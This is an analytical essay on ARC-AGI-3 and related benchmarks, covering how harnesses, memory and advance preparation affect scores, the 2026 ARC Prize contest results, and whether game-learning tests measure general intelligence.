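This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's own experiment, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on games that aren't public. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, but without it Astra did far better with more reasoning, presumably because it had to reconstruct so much on every turn. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

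Oddly, the bottom two rows show that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little when it used the Standard harness. Without private reasoning, it may have worked through problems in its replies, which the harness kept. The difference may also be luck, since each figure is from one run.

The bottom row also suggests that the adapter helps in other ways besides keeping private reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles long histories.

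The model clearly mattered to the 99.9% score too, although Constantin's title credits the harness instead. Sol scored 38.3% with the same two memory features in OpenAI's test, though on different games. With the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's.

### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline excludes people who got stuck on a level. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That description is based on the adapter run. But even a score of 62.7% might be higher than an average person's, if OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the public games roughly holds for the semi-private ones.

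Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. Systems that search by brute force still do. Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it. But they cost much more than people. The adapter run at maximum effort cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

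Astra's notes show what it carried from move to move. In the game s5i5, which has colored mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate, it recorded each mechanism's length and the coordinates of the buttons that control it. It then wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step stands for a color. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like this, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact. A line of such notes can replace thousands of characters of grid, which helps most when space is limited.

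ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs, using an outside harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. The levels are supposed to test this kind of accumulation, and here people can read it in the programs. But the human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

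The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is. ARC Prize's examples can't show this, because they are selected moments from games with fixed rules.

### Memory and human help

A harness can raise a score by saving what the model has learned or by giving it someone else's knowledge. In ls20, for example, it could save the model's discovery that a tile changes the key's color, or it could tell the model to look for tiles that change the key. Only the advice undermines a test of learning, because it gives the model prior knowledge that the designers tried to keep out.

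ARC Prize had this second kind of harness in mind at launch. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 rose from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could evidently read the grids and send moves, so the test's format wasn't what held it back. It also concludes that scores obtained with a harness designed around a few games are a poor measure of general ability, because the harness's benefits don't reliably carry over to other games.

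The first conclusion is well supported. The second relies on an extreme pair of games, one of which is also hard for people, and on the assumption that the whole benefit came from human strategy. ARC Prize (2026) later compared the Duke harness to one in which a model writes and runs Python code in a live session. A live session can also store a model's findings, so part of the jump on tr87 may have come from better memory, which the experiment didn't separate from strategy.

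Some harnesses provide memory but let the model decide what to store. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which a model can save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, it started with no memories or ready-made tools.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar approach used in ARC Prize's competition. The agent writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files, which remain available after the earlier conversation is gone. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. But people built the whole system for this benchmark, and Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so memory alone doesn't explain the score.

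Nvidia's Agentic Variation Operators, or AVO, is harder to classify. Nvidia first used this coding agent to speed up programs for its chips, in one case running it for seven days. AVO keeps a lasting record of its results and reasoning, and a supervisor program intervenes when the agent keeps repeating itself without progress. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 moves and scored 100%.

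The same model scored about 30% in ARC Prize's test, but NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The reasoning settings and much else differed, and AVO played only the public games. NVIDIA also borrowed parts of the interface from VISTA, another harness used for ARC-AGI-3, so the system had some help aimed at the benchmark. A perfect score on the public games isn't conclusive by itself, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

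### Is it fair to test a model without its usual memory?

At launch, ARC Prize argued that a general AI system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. *ARC-AGI-3* compares its official test to a person walking into the testing center for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who designed software around it. It therefore gave all models the same short prompt and listed results from specialized harnesses on a separate leaderboard.

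OpenAI objected that no benchmark measures a model in isolation. Its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it stays available in the products people use. Deleting that reasoning is also a choice of harness, and it tests the models under conditions that don't normally occur in use. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that best match real use.

Chollet partly conceded the point in his reply, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

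This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction but excludes the Duke harness. AVO would probably fail because of its interface, although its underlying agent is general.

The paper partly anticipated this change, predicting that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside companies' own systems, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to a built-in feature of OpenAI's o1. The boundary between a model and its harness therefore depends partly on whose computers run the software, which is an awkward basis for deciding what counts as intelligence.

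ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of results. It still thinks a future general AI should be able to beat the games with the Standard harness. This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down is a useful ability, and Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows how far a model can get with it. But the human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's policy is to try to give people and machines the same test, and the Provider Adapter comes closer to that in this respect.

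A model may score low with the Standard harness because it failed to learn or because it failed to write down what it learned. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% would have looked like a limit on its learning if ARC Prize hadn't also run the adapter. But scores with the adapter have reached the ceiling, so they separate the top models less well. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, where it can't score any higher.

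## Can developers prepare a system for a test of unprepared learning?

Developers can prepare a model for games it has never seen by having it practice on many similar ones, as a student might prepare for an exam. ARC Prize's official scores come from games that the public has never seen. When it awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that these games "can't be memorized" because the test set is hidden, which is true of the individual games but doesn't rule out this kind of practice.

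### How to defeat a hidden test

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to prepare a system for such a test. A developer has a model invent and solve tasks like the test's public ones. The developer then checks the solutions and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model repeats the process. After millions of tasks, it may have little left to work out when it takes the real test.

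This only works if a computer can check the answers, which is easy for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2. For example, a developer can write a short program that fills every closed shape in a grid with red, then run it on random grids to produce as many before-and-after pairs as they want. The "after" grid in each pair is the correct answer.

Every puzzle in these benchmarks follows a different rule, but the rules share basic ideas, such as filling, reflecting and counting. Suppose each puzzle combines three of 100 such ideas. There are 161,700 possible combinations, and a million random practice puzzles would include all but about 0.2% of them. The model would have practiced nearly all the combinations even if every hidden puzzle were unique. If each puzzle combined five ideas, there would be 75 million combinations, and a million puzzles would cover only about 1.3% of them.

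The public puzzles reveal a lot about the hidden ones, even though real puzzles don't come from a fixed list of ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that the public training puzzles are meant to introduce all the core knowledge a solver needs. Vakde goes further in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, writing that the training puzzles contain every concept in the evaluation puzzles.

Benefiting from this kind of practice also requires some ability to adapt, because a hidden puzzle is never quite the same as a practice puzzle. ARC Prize thinks that reasoning models can handle small differences, but that older language models couldn't because they could only recall and blend what they had seen. A model that adapts better can therefore also benefit more from preparation.

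A hidden test can also become less reliable through repeated use. Suppose 1,000 unrelated systems would each solve half of all puzzles of a certain type. On a set of 100 puzzles, the highest-scoring system would get about 66% by luck. If developers keep whichever version scores highest, they gradually fit their systems to the hidden set without seeing any of it. ARC Prize acknowledged in 2024 that ARC-AGI-1's private set was imperfect, as it had only 100 puzzles and hadn't changed since 2019.

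### Preparing for a task or for a type of task

ARC Prize distinguishes two ways of preparing a system for its games. *Task-specific overfitting* is preparation for particular games the developer has seen, such as storing a route through the first level of ls20. *Domain-specific overfitting* is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as training a model on thousands of homemade games with hidden rules and successive levels. The stored route is useless in a hidden game, but the training may help a great deal.

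Developers can also prepare for a type of task without training a model. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten grid operations. More recently, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* investigates why an agent specialized for ARC-AGI-3 can beat a general one even when both have the relevant information about the games. The specialized agent has two main adaptations. It sorts its observations by level and attempt, and its software controls when to restart a level.

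### What the evidence from ARC-AGI-1 and 2 proves

People see an ARC puzzle as colored squares, but a language model receives a grid of digits. In the benchmark's color code, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize's test prompt mentions neither the benchmark nor the colors. Yet when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

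A lucky guess is very unlikely. Even if the model had been given the ten colors to choose from, it would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing the right colors for two digits. The model must have learned the code in training and recognized the puzzles from their format.

That proves the model was exposed to the benchmark, but not that Google trained it on lookalike puzzles. The color code is public, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages about ARC. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. *ARC Prize 2025* asserts that models are now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but ARC Prize says it can't tell whether this is accidental or intentional. It believes the exposure helps models solve the puzzles but couldn't measure by how much.

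Evaluators could investigate this by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols, much as Khouja and colleagues respelled languages. A large drop in the score would suggest that recognizing the format had helped. But a small drop wouldn't show that the model was unprepared, because it could still use anything it had learned about the rules.

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA, who won the 2025 contest as team NVARC, deliberately prepared their system for the test. Their fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the system made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. It also used *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each new puzzle. The score doesn't show how much the advance preparation and the learning during the test each contributed.

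Systems with much less preparation offer a rough comparison:

| System | What it brought to the test | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | No earlier training; it learns from one puzzle at a time | 20 | 4 |
| Vakde's model | No earlier training; it learns from all the available puzzles, without the test answers | 44 | 7 |
| AlexNot | No neural network, but built-in pattern-matchers for core knowledge | – | 13.3 |
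| NVARC | A fine-tuned model and many synthetic puzzles | – | 24.0 |

*ARC Prize 2025* reports the figures for CompressARC, and Case and Danger present AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. We can't attribute the gap between CompressARC's 4% and NVARC's 24% to preparation alone, because the methods differ in many ways and the scores in the table don't all come from the same set of puzzles. But the table does show that some puzzles can be solved without practice. CompressARC starts with random weights and uses only the puzzle it is solving, so its correct answers can't come from practice on similar puzzles. Its designers still helped by choosing a method that looks for the shortest description of each puzzle.

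### How ARC-AGI-3 guards against preparation

ARC Prize concluded from its experience with Gemini 3 that hidden tasks must be deliberately different from the public ones, so it changed how it divides its tasks.

ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 withheld ones, so developers have far less to imitate. The withheld games also cover a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones. A developer who generates any number of combinations of the ideas in the public games will still miss ideas that appear only in the withheld games.

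ARC Prize also excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released the program mentioned earlier, which scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. This works because the same moves produce the same results each time. The program is an even simpler version of Chollet's hashtable, since it stores good moves and doesn't need a rule for matching new situations to old ones. Because a program with no intelligence can get a perfect score on the public games, such a score doesn't prove that a system is intelligent.

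A trained model can have the same weakness as the replay program, but it is harder to spot. Its developers may have used the public games in training, or designed its software after playing them, and ARC Prize can't rule this out. Many reported results still come from these games. Banwait compares systems tested on the hidden contest games with systems tested on the public ones, including NVIDIA's AVO, and marks all the results on the public games as self-reported.

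ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games separate from the fully private ones because some ways of testing are more likely to leak games than others. When it tests a company's model over the internet, the semi-private games pass through the company's computers, where somebody could record them. ARC Prize accepts this small risk. Contest entries run without internet access, so the fully private games never reach the entrants. This is safer, but it excludes models that run only on their developers' computers.

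These defenses work better against preparation for particular games than against preparation for this type of game. ARC Prize can keep specialized software off its official leaderboard because it runs the tests itself. It can't control what companies use as training data, and promises only to discount direct targeting of the benchmark "to the extent possible". All 135 games also share a basic format, which a developer could train a model to expect without knowing any of the hidden mechanics.

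Games are also as easy to check automatically as puzzles, since the software detects when a player completes a level. Inventing good games is harder, and ARC Prize's developers often found it more difficult to think of ideas than to program them. The more of this work AI can do, the easier it will be to produce practice games in large numbers.

### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from the hidden part of the test. Luck might explain a difference of a few points on the 120 private puzzles, but it can't explain a 67-point difference.

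Three other teams passed 85%, the target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. No earlier score is comparable, because this was the first contest with the full set of games. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

Participation also grew, from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025 to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two tracks. Participants could build on the previous year's winning solutions, which ARC Prize had published. Case and Danger combined NVARC's winning system with AlexNot, which uses a very different method. They scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, far below the new winner.

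Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard after training from scratch. The model hadn't been trained on internet text, but it may still have had a lot of practice with ARC. "From scratch" only means that training began with random weights, and the training material may well have included large numbers of puzzles.

### What one leading entry learned during the test

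Frieder's system, which was mentioned earlier for its use of files as memory, scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both figures are from the public leaderboards, which rank entries during the contest, so they aren't directly comparable with the winners' final scores. (On Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest, "public" means that everyone can see the ranking. The tasks are still hidden.)

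In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents learn only through their working memory and files, by testing ideas about the rules in short series of moves. The games don't change the model's weights, and the system has no separately trained strategy for exploring.

On ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on a puzzle independently. Each writes and tests programs to find one that turns the first grid of each example pair into the second. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A program that fits all the examples is a good sign that the agents have found the rule, although a wrong rule can sometimes fit them too.

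But the system had been prepared extensively before it attempted any of these tasks. It is based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Frieder's software recorded what the agents did in the same setup as the contest's. These recordings supported further training by *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate recorded output, and by reinforcement learning.

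One of the submissions Frieder selected in each track used weights from the reinforcement learning. The ARC-AGI-2 submission used them from the start, while the ARC-AGI-3 submission switched to them after six of the nine hours allowed.

This mixture of preparation and learning makes it harder to tell how well the system learns. The agents had to discover the rules of each game during the test, but their skill at doing so may have depended on earlier practice in the same setup.

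### Better learning or better preparation?

The simplest argument that the systems became better at learning is that they solved tasks nobody had shown them. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games also differ from the public ones by design, and developers had only about eight months between the launch and the contest results. General-purpose models improved in the same period without software made for the games. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% when ARC Prize tested it with the Standard harness. According to Faisal, ARC Prize also links the progress to AI's new mathematical proofs because it thinks both require setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If it is right, at least part of the improvement did not come from practicing on grids.

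Better preparation is a more serious possibility for ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles have the same format as those from 2019, and by December 2026 developers had been able to study the public ones for over a year and a half. Contestants also build their systems specifically for the benchmark, a kind of preparation that ARC Prize tries to keep off its official leaderboard. The contest allows this, since it aims to encourage new methods and make them public, so the 91.25% score reflects both the system and its developers' work on this type of puzzle.

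I suspect that preparation accounts for more of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 than of the progress on ARC-AGI-3, but we can't establish this from the published scores. The two explanations are also compatible. Harlow's monkeys learned new problems quickly because they had practiced on hundreds of old ones. In Chollet's terms, preparation lowers the developer-aware generalization difficulty, so the same score is a smaller achievement for a prepared system, even if the system learns during the test.

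To separate the explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes ARC-like material, then test both on the same hidden tasks. If the copy trained without that material did almost as well, the score would mostly reflect a general ability to learn. If it did much worse, preparation would explain most of the result. Li and colleagues' filtering of LittleLearner's training text shows that something like this is possible, but it would be expensive for a large model. Comparing Frieder's submissions with and without the reinforcement learning would cost less, but it would measure only the effect of the last stage of preparation.

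Outsiders can test a company's model on new tasks, even though they can't retrain it. The new tasks would need to look and work differently from the old ones but be about as hard for people, and the model's training would need to have ended before anyone published them. If the model did much worse on the new tasks while people did equally well, preparation probably accounted for much of its earlier score.

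The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came close to this experiment, and the best of the four models tested scored 0.5%. But the official harness deleted the models' reasoning after every move, so we can't tell how much the unfamiliar tasks contributed to the low scores. The next opportunity may be ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027. However, it is supposed to require inventing new ideas, so a low score could mean that the tasks are harder rather than that developers had prepared models well for the old ones.

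*Continual-ARC* (2026) applies a similar comparison to what an agent learns while it works. After a series of tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was tested once on tasks it had seen and once on new ones. On the familiar tasks, it used 37% less of its budget in ARC-AGI-2 and 13% less in ARC-AGI-3 than a version that started afresh. It used no less on the new tasks, so the experience had helped it with particular tasks but not with others of the same type.

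These are initial results from one model that went through each series once, and remembering a series of tasks is very different from training on millions of tasks. But the design would also work for the contest systems if researchers added a test with an unfamiliar type of task. A system that had become a better learner would improve on both the familiar and unfamiliar types, while one that had only prepared better would improve only on new tasks of the type it had practiced.

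## Does learning well on one curriculum show general intelligence?

Even a system that learned ARC-AGI-3's games without special preparation would show only that it learns games of this type well. Before calling it generally intelligent, we would need to decide which other tasks it should be able to learn and whether intelligence includes knowledge as well. Researchers disagree about both, and they have little evidence on whether systems that learn well in one test also learn well in others.

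### Human tasks or all tasks?

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for any agent, so their definition of intelligence covers all computable environments. José Hernández-Orallo, one of Animal-AI's designers, has a similar goal for *universal psychometrics*, which would measure the abilities of people, animals and machines on common scales. Chollet thinks a claim of general intelligence means nothing unless it specifies a range of tasks, and that the range should be human tasks.

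Chollet points out that human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than if they followed the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. If human intelligence is general only within a certain range of tasks, it is strange to measure human-like AI against all possible tasks.

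The no free lunch theorem seems to support Chollet. Under the theorem, all learners perform the same on average over all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. Suppose a learner sees two zeros and has to predict the next digit, which can be 0 or 1. If both digits are equally likely, no method beats guessing. The same is true of longer sequences, so any method that does well on some of them has to do badly on others.

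But Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so a learner that expects simple patterns, such as a third zero, can do better than average on their scale. The theorem shows only that some tasks have to count more than others, not that human tasks are the right ones to use. Legg and Hutter's weights and Chollet's human range are two ways to make some tasks count more.

The best argument for a universal scale is that a human scale can't measure abilities that people lack. ARC Prize rejected games that fewer than two people could complete, so a system gets no credit for being able to learn them. A test designed around human senses can also underrate other learners, as Warren's visual tests did with rats.

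Something similar may have happened to language models. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. People needed fewer moves than the models in the original games but not in the text versions, which suggests that part of the models' original difficulty was visual. The evidence is weak because some puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text.

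*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its harness shows a model pictures of a game and lets it look back at any earlier picture. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. When the researchers drew the same games in 3D, its score fell to 84.1% and it needed more than twice as many moves. The rules had not changed, so the score depends on how easily a model can see what is going on as well as how well it learns.

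Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, propose a human-centered range much wider than ARC Prize's, consisting of all the games that people could design for other people and enjoy. They argue that games have always prepared people for real life, and that a universal scale would give most of its weight to games nobody would want to build or play. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the paper, so someone interested in universal measurement can evidently also support testing AI on human games. A human range is useful for finding out how close AI is to people, but it's a poor way to find out what else AI can learn.

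### Does knowledge count?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. The areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistics on human test results. One area is general knowledge, and two others (mathematics, and reading and writing) also depend heavily on what a system already knows.

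A hypothetical System G knows a great deal but can't work out new rules or remember new information for long. Another, System H, is excellent at both but has never been taught school subjects.

| Area | System G | System H |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 5 | 10 |
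| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 10 |
| Working memory, vision, hearing and speed | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **85** | **60** |

A test like ARC-AGI-3 would rank H far above G, but Hendrycks and colleagues' score puts G well ahead. Even 60 is too high for H, because some of the vision and speed tests also require knowledge. H could still catch up by studying, while G would not improve.

An employer who needs help today might reasonably prefer G, and we wouldn't normally call an adult who knows nothing well educated. But the theory behind the ten areas describes people, who have to learn whatever they know. As Chollet argued about chess, a machine's knowledge is much weaker evidence that it learns well than a person's is.

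Learning counts toward the ten-area score, but the closest equivalent to ARC-AGI-3 is worth only 1% of the total. It is a card-sorting test in which the player has to discover an unstated rule from feedback. Discovering rules from examples, as in the original ARC puzzles, is worth 4%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for both card sorting and storing long-term memories.

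*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores for each area lets a high score in one hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would be severely impaired, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas.

They also identify a weakness in models' long-term memory, which ARC-AGI-3 largely does not test. Models can compensate by keeping a very long text in working memory, but this becomes expensive and fails on tasks that take days or weeks. A model could therefore get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's short games and still be unable to learn a job over several months.

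### One method on three benchmarks

If learning ability is general, something that helps a system learn in one unfamiliar world should help in others. Zeng and colleagues tested this with Schema, their harness for simulating games. The model works in four steps:

1. **Hypothesize.** It writes a program that keeps track of the objects in the game and predicts what each move will do.
2. **Check.** The harness runs the program on every move so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
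3. **Plan.** The harness searches the program for moves that lead to a target the model has chosen. The target can be winning the level or setting up an experiment.
4. **Act.** The harness makes the moves one at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

In ls20, for example, the program might predict that the key will stay orange when the player steps on an unfamiliar tile. If the key turns blue, the harness cancels the remaining moves, and the model adds a rule about color.

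The three benchmarks look very different. DiG-bench presents its games as short strings of text, and players lose lives for wrong answers. MazeBench is a 3D world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect.

| Benchmark | Model | Without Schema | With Schema | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games (RHAE) | Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 100% by definition |
| DiG-bench, public games won (of 21) | GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 21 | At least one person won each game on the first try |
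| MazeBench, gems after 20,673 moves | GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 30 | 29 (final median of the top 50 players) |

The comparison systems for ARC-AGI-3 and MazeBench could also write code and keep notes, so Schema's advantage on those benchmarks doesn't come just from having tools. The DiG-bench comparison used a basic harness, and the gap was larger when Astra reasoned less. At medium effort, Schema won 19 games and lost 34 lives, compared with 11 games and 96 lives for the basic harness.

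Schema finished its MazeBench run with 33 gems after 27,819 moves, while the top 50 players had averaged 65,876 moves. Schema also reused knowledge within that world. In one room, it learned how sliding on ice works, and about 25,000 moves later it used that rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze. By then, the harness had shortened the model's conversation at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program.

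To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest public ARC-AGI-3 games. The full system scored 72.9%. Its score fell to:

- 62.3% without checks against past moves
- 59.2% without the planning tools
- 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of a program
- 52.4% when it didn't stop after a wrong prediction

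The last change hurt performance the most. In ls20, the model planned as if it could refuel twice at the same place. After the first sign of a problem, it made 42 more moves and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the moves in this version came after a failed prediction in the same plan.

These results show that a good learning method can help in several unfamiliar worlds, but not that a model that learns well in one will learn well in the others, because Zeng and colleagues didn't run the same model with Schema on all three benchmarks. In each benchmark, players also discover fixed rules by making moves, which is ideal for a system that writes rules as programs. Skills such as negotiating or caring for a patient may be much harder to express as programs.

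Methods other than writing programs also work. Sol scored 96.7% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema and 99.0% with VISTA, which uses pictures and ordinary language.

### The same models on other tests

Han and colleagues come closer to testing whether one system does well everywhere, because they used Sol and VISTA on several benchmarks. The system completed 63% of GameWorld's 170 browser-game tasks, more than a person who was new to the games, though only one such person was tested. It also scored 63% on puzzles that require tracing a path through a maze or following tangled lines, while people scored 92%. These puzzles don't test learning, but the result shows that a system can get 99% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and still struggle with something most adults find easy.

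Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* checks learning more directly by having models play an obscure wilderness adventure board game ten times, with notes to help them remember what they learned. The score is the better of the last two games. Epoch AI then compares it with the score of a fresh copy of the model that plays only two games.

In July 2026, Epoch AI found that eight practice games produced no measurable gain, and some models did worse. The models it was testing that summer included Fable 5 and Sol, which both score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games with Schema. Learning a game's rules within one attempt apparently didn't guarantee that a model could improve its strategy over several attempts. However, the two tests used different software, and Epoch AI accepts that its setup may not bring out the models' full ability.

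By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five of the game's 21 objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Newer models have therefore improved on both ARC-AGI-3 and this board game. We would expect this if they had become better learners in general, but better note-taking could explain much of the improvement.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the game also show that a high score can come from a narrow discovery. Astra found a card that let it avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had found it too. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find one trick.

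### AutumnBench and AI GameStore

Two other benchmarks use games to compare how people and AI learn, but they make nearly opposite choices about prior knowledge and goals.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which separates learning from testing. Players first explore a small grid world for as long as they like, with no goal and no points. They must then predict a hidden part of a picture, notice when a rule changes, or bring about a particular arrangement. A player who has found only one way to win would do badly, because the questions are about how the world works.

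AI GameStore adapts popular games from Apple's App Store and the game shop Steam. A language model writes a simplified version, and a person plays it and asks for corrections, which takes about 30 minutes per game. Because new games are quick to make, the designers can keep replacing old ones. Players see a description of the game and have two minutes to score as many points as possible.

| | AutumnBench | AI GameStore |
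|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 129 problems in 43 grid worlds | 100 games, 10 of them public |
| Familiarity | New worlds, some like known games | Adapted from popular games |
| What counts | Understanding the world after exploring it | Points during play |
| People tested | 517 | 106 |
| Human standard | 80th percentile on each problem | Median on each game |
| Original AI result | Five models, all below the human standard | Best of seven models reached 8.5, where people score 100 |

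AutumnBench's human standard is a composite of good attempts, so it is higher than a typical person's performance. Twenty people tried each problem, and the human score was perfect if five of them solved it. Warrier and colleagues chose this standard because many participants made little effort.

Their records of how people explored are more informative than the size of the gap. People often restarted a world and repeated similar moves, as if rerunning an experiment, and sometimes did nothing to see what would happen. Restarting and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's different actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also tended to stick with a rule despite seeing evidence against it. These models all date from 2025, so current ones may explore quite differently.

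AI GameStore's results have already changed a lot. With VISTA, Sol scored about 120, 149 and 140 in three runs on the ten public games, above the human median of 100. Han and colleagues acknowledge that those games may have been in Sol's training data, and nobody has reported a comparable result on the 90 private games.

The way Ying and colleagues combine scores also makes both the old and new results hard to interpret. They limit each game's score to between 1 and 10,000, then take the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A model that got 30 on six games and 1 on the other four would score 7.7 overall, although its ordinary average would be 18.4. A model can also score above 100 overall while doing worse than the median person on most of the games. For example, one that got 85 on nine games and 10,000 on the tenth would score 137.

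Two minutes is also very little time to learn. People who have played similar games on their phones probably start with an advantage. Ying and colleagues don't try to remove it, because they want to test the abilities that human games normally require. AI GameStore covers more of what people play, but AutumnBench is the better test of whether a system has understood something new.

### Did ARC scores signal practical advances?

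Learning tests would matter more if their results predicted what AI could soon do elsewhere. ARC Prize claims that its first two benchmarks did this. *ARC-AGI-3* says the benchmarks' main achievement was "signaling and quantifying the arrival" of reasoning models and useful coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. The paper describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time that precisely identified the start of this change.

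Chollet argued in 2019 that deep learning generalized only locally, which correctly implied that more training data alone wouldn't solve his puzzles. Language models grew enormously over the next five years but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 arrived. As of March 2026, non-reasoning language models still did poorly. This successful prediction was about the benchmark, not practical uses of AI.

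*ARC-AGI-3* links a rise in scores to advances in coding agents that had already happened when ARC Prize published the paper. The order of events fits this link, but reasoning models also improved at mathematics and programming, so tests of those skills could have signaled the same change. The paper also says that current AI can automate work where models have enough knowledge and can check their answers exactly. If so, a benchmark that tries to exclude knowledge can measure only part of what makes AI useful.

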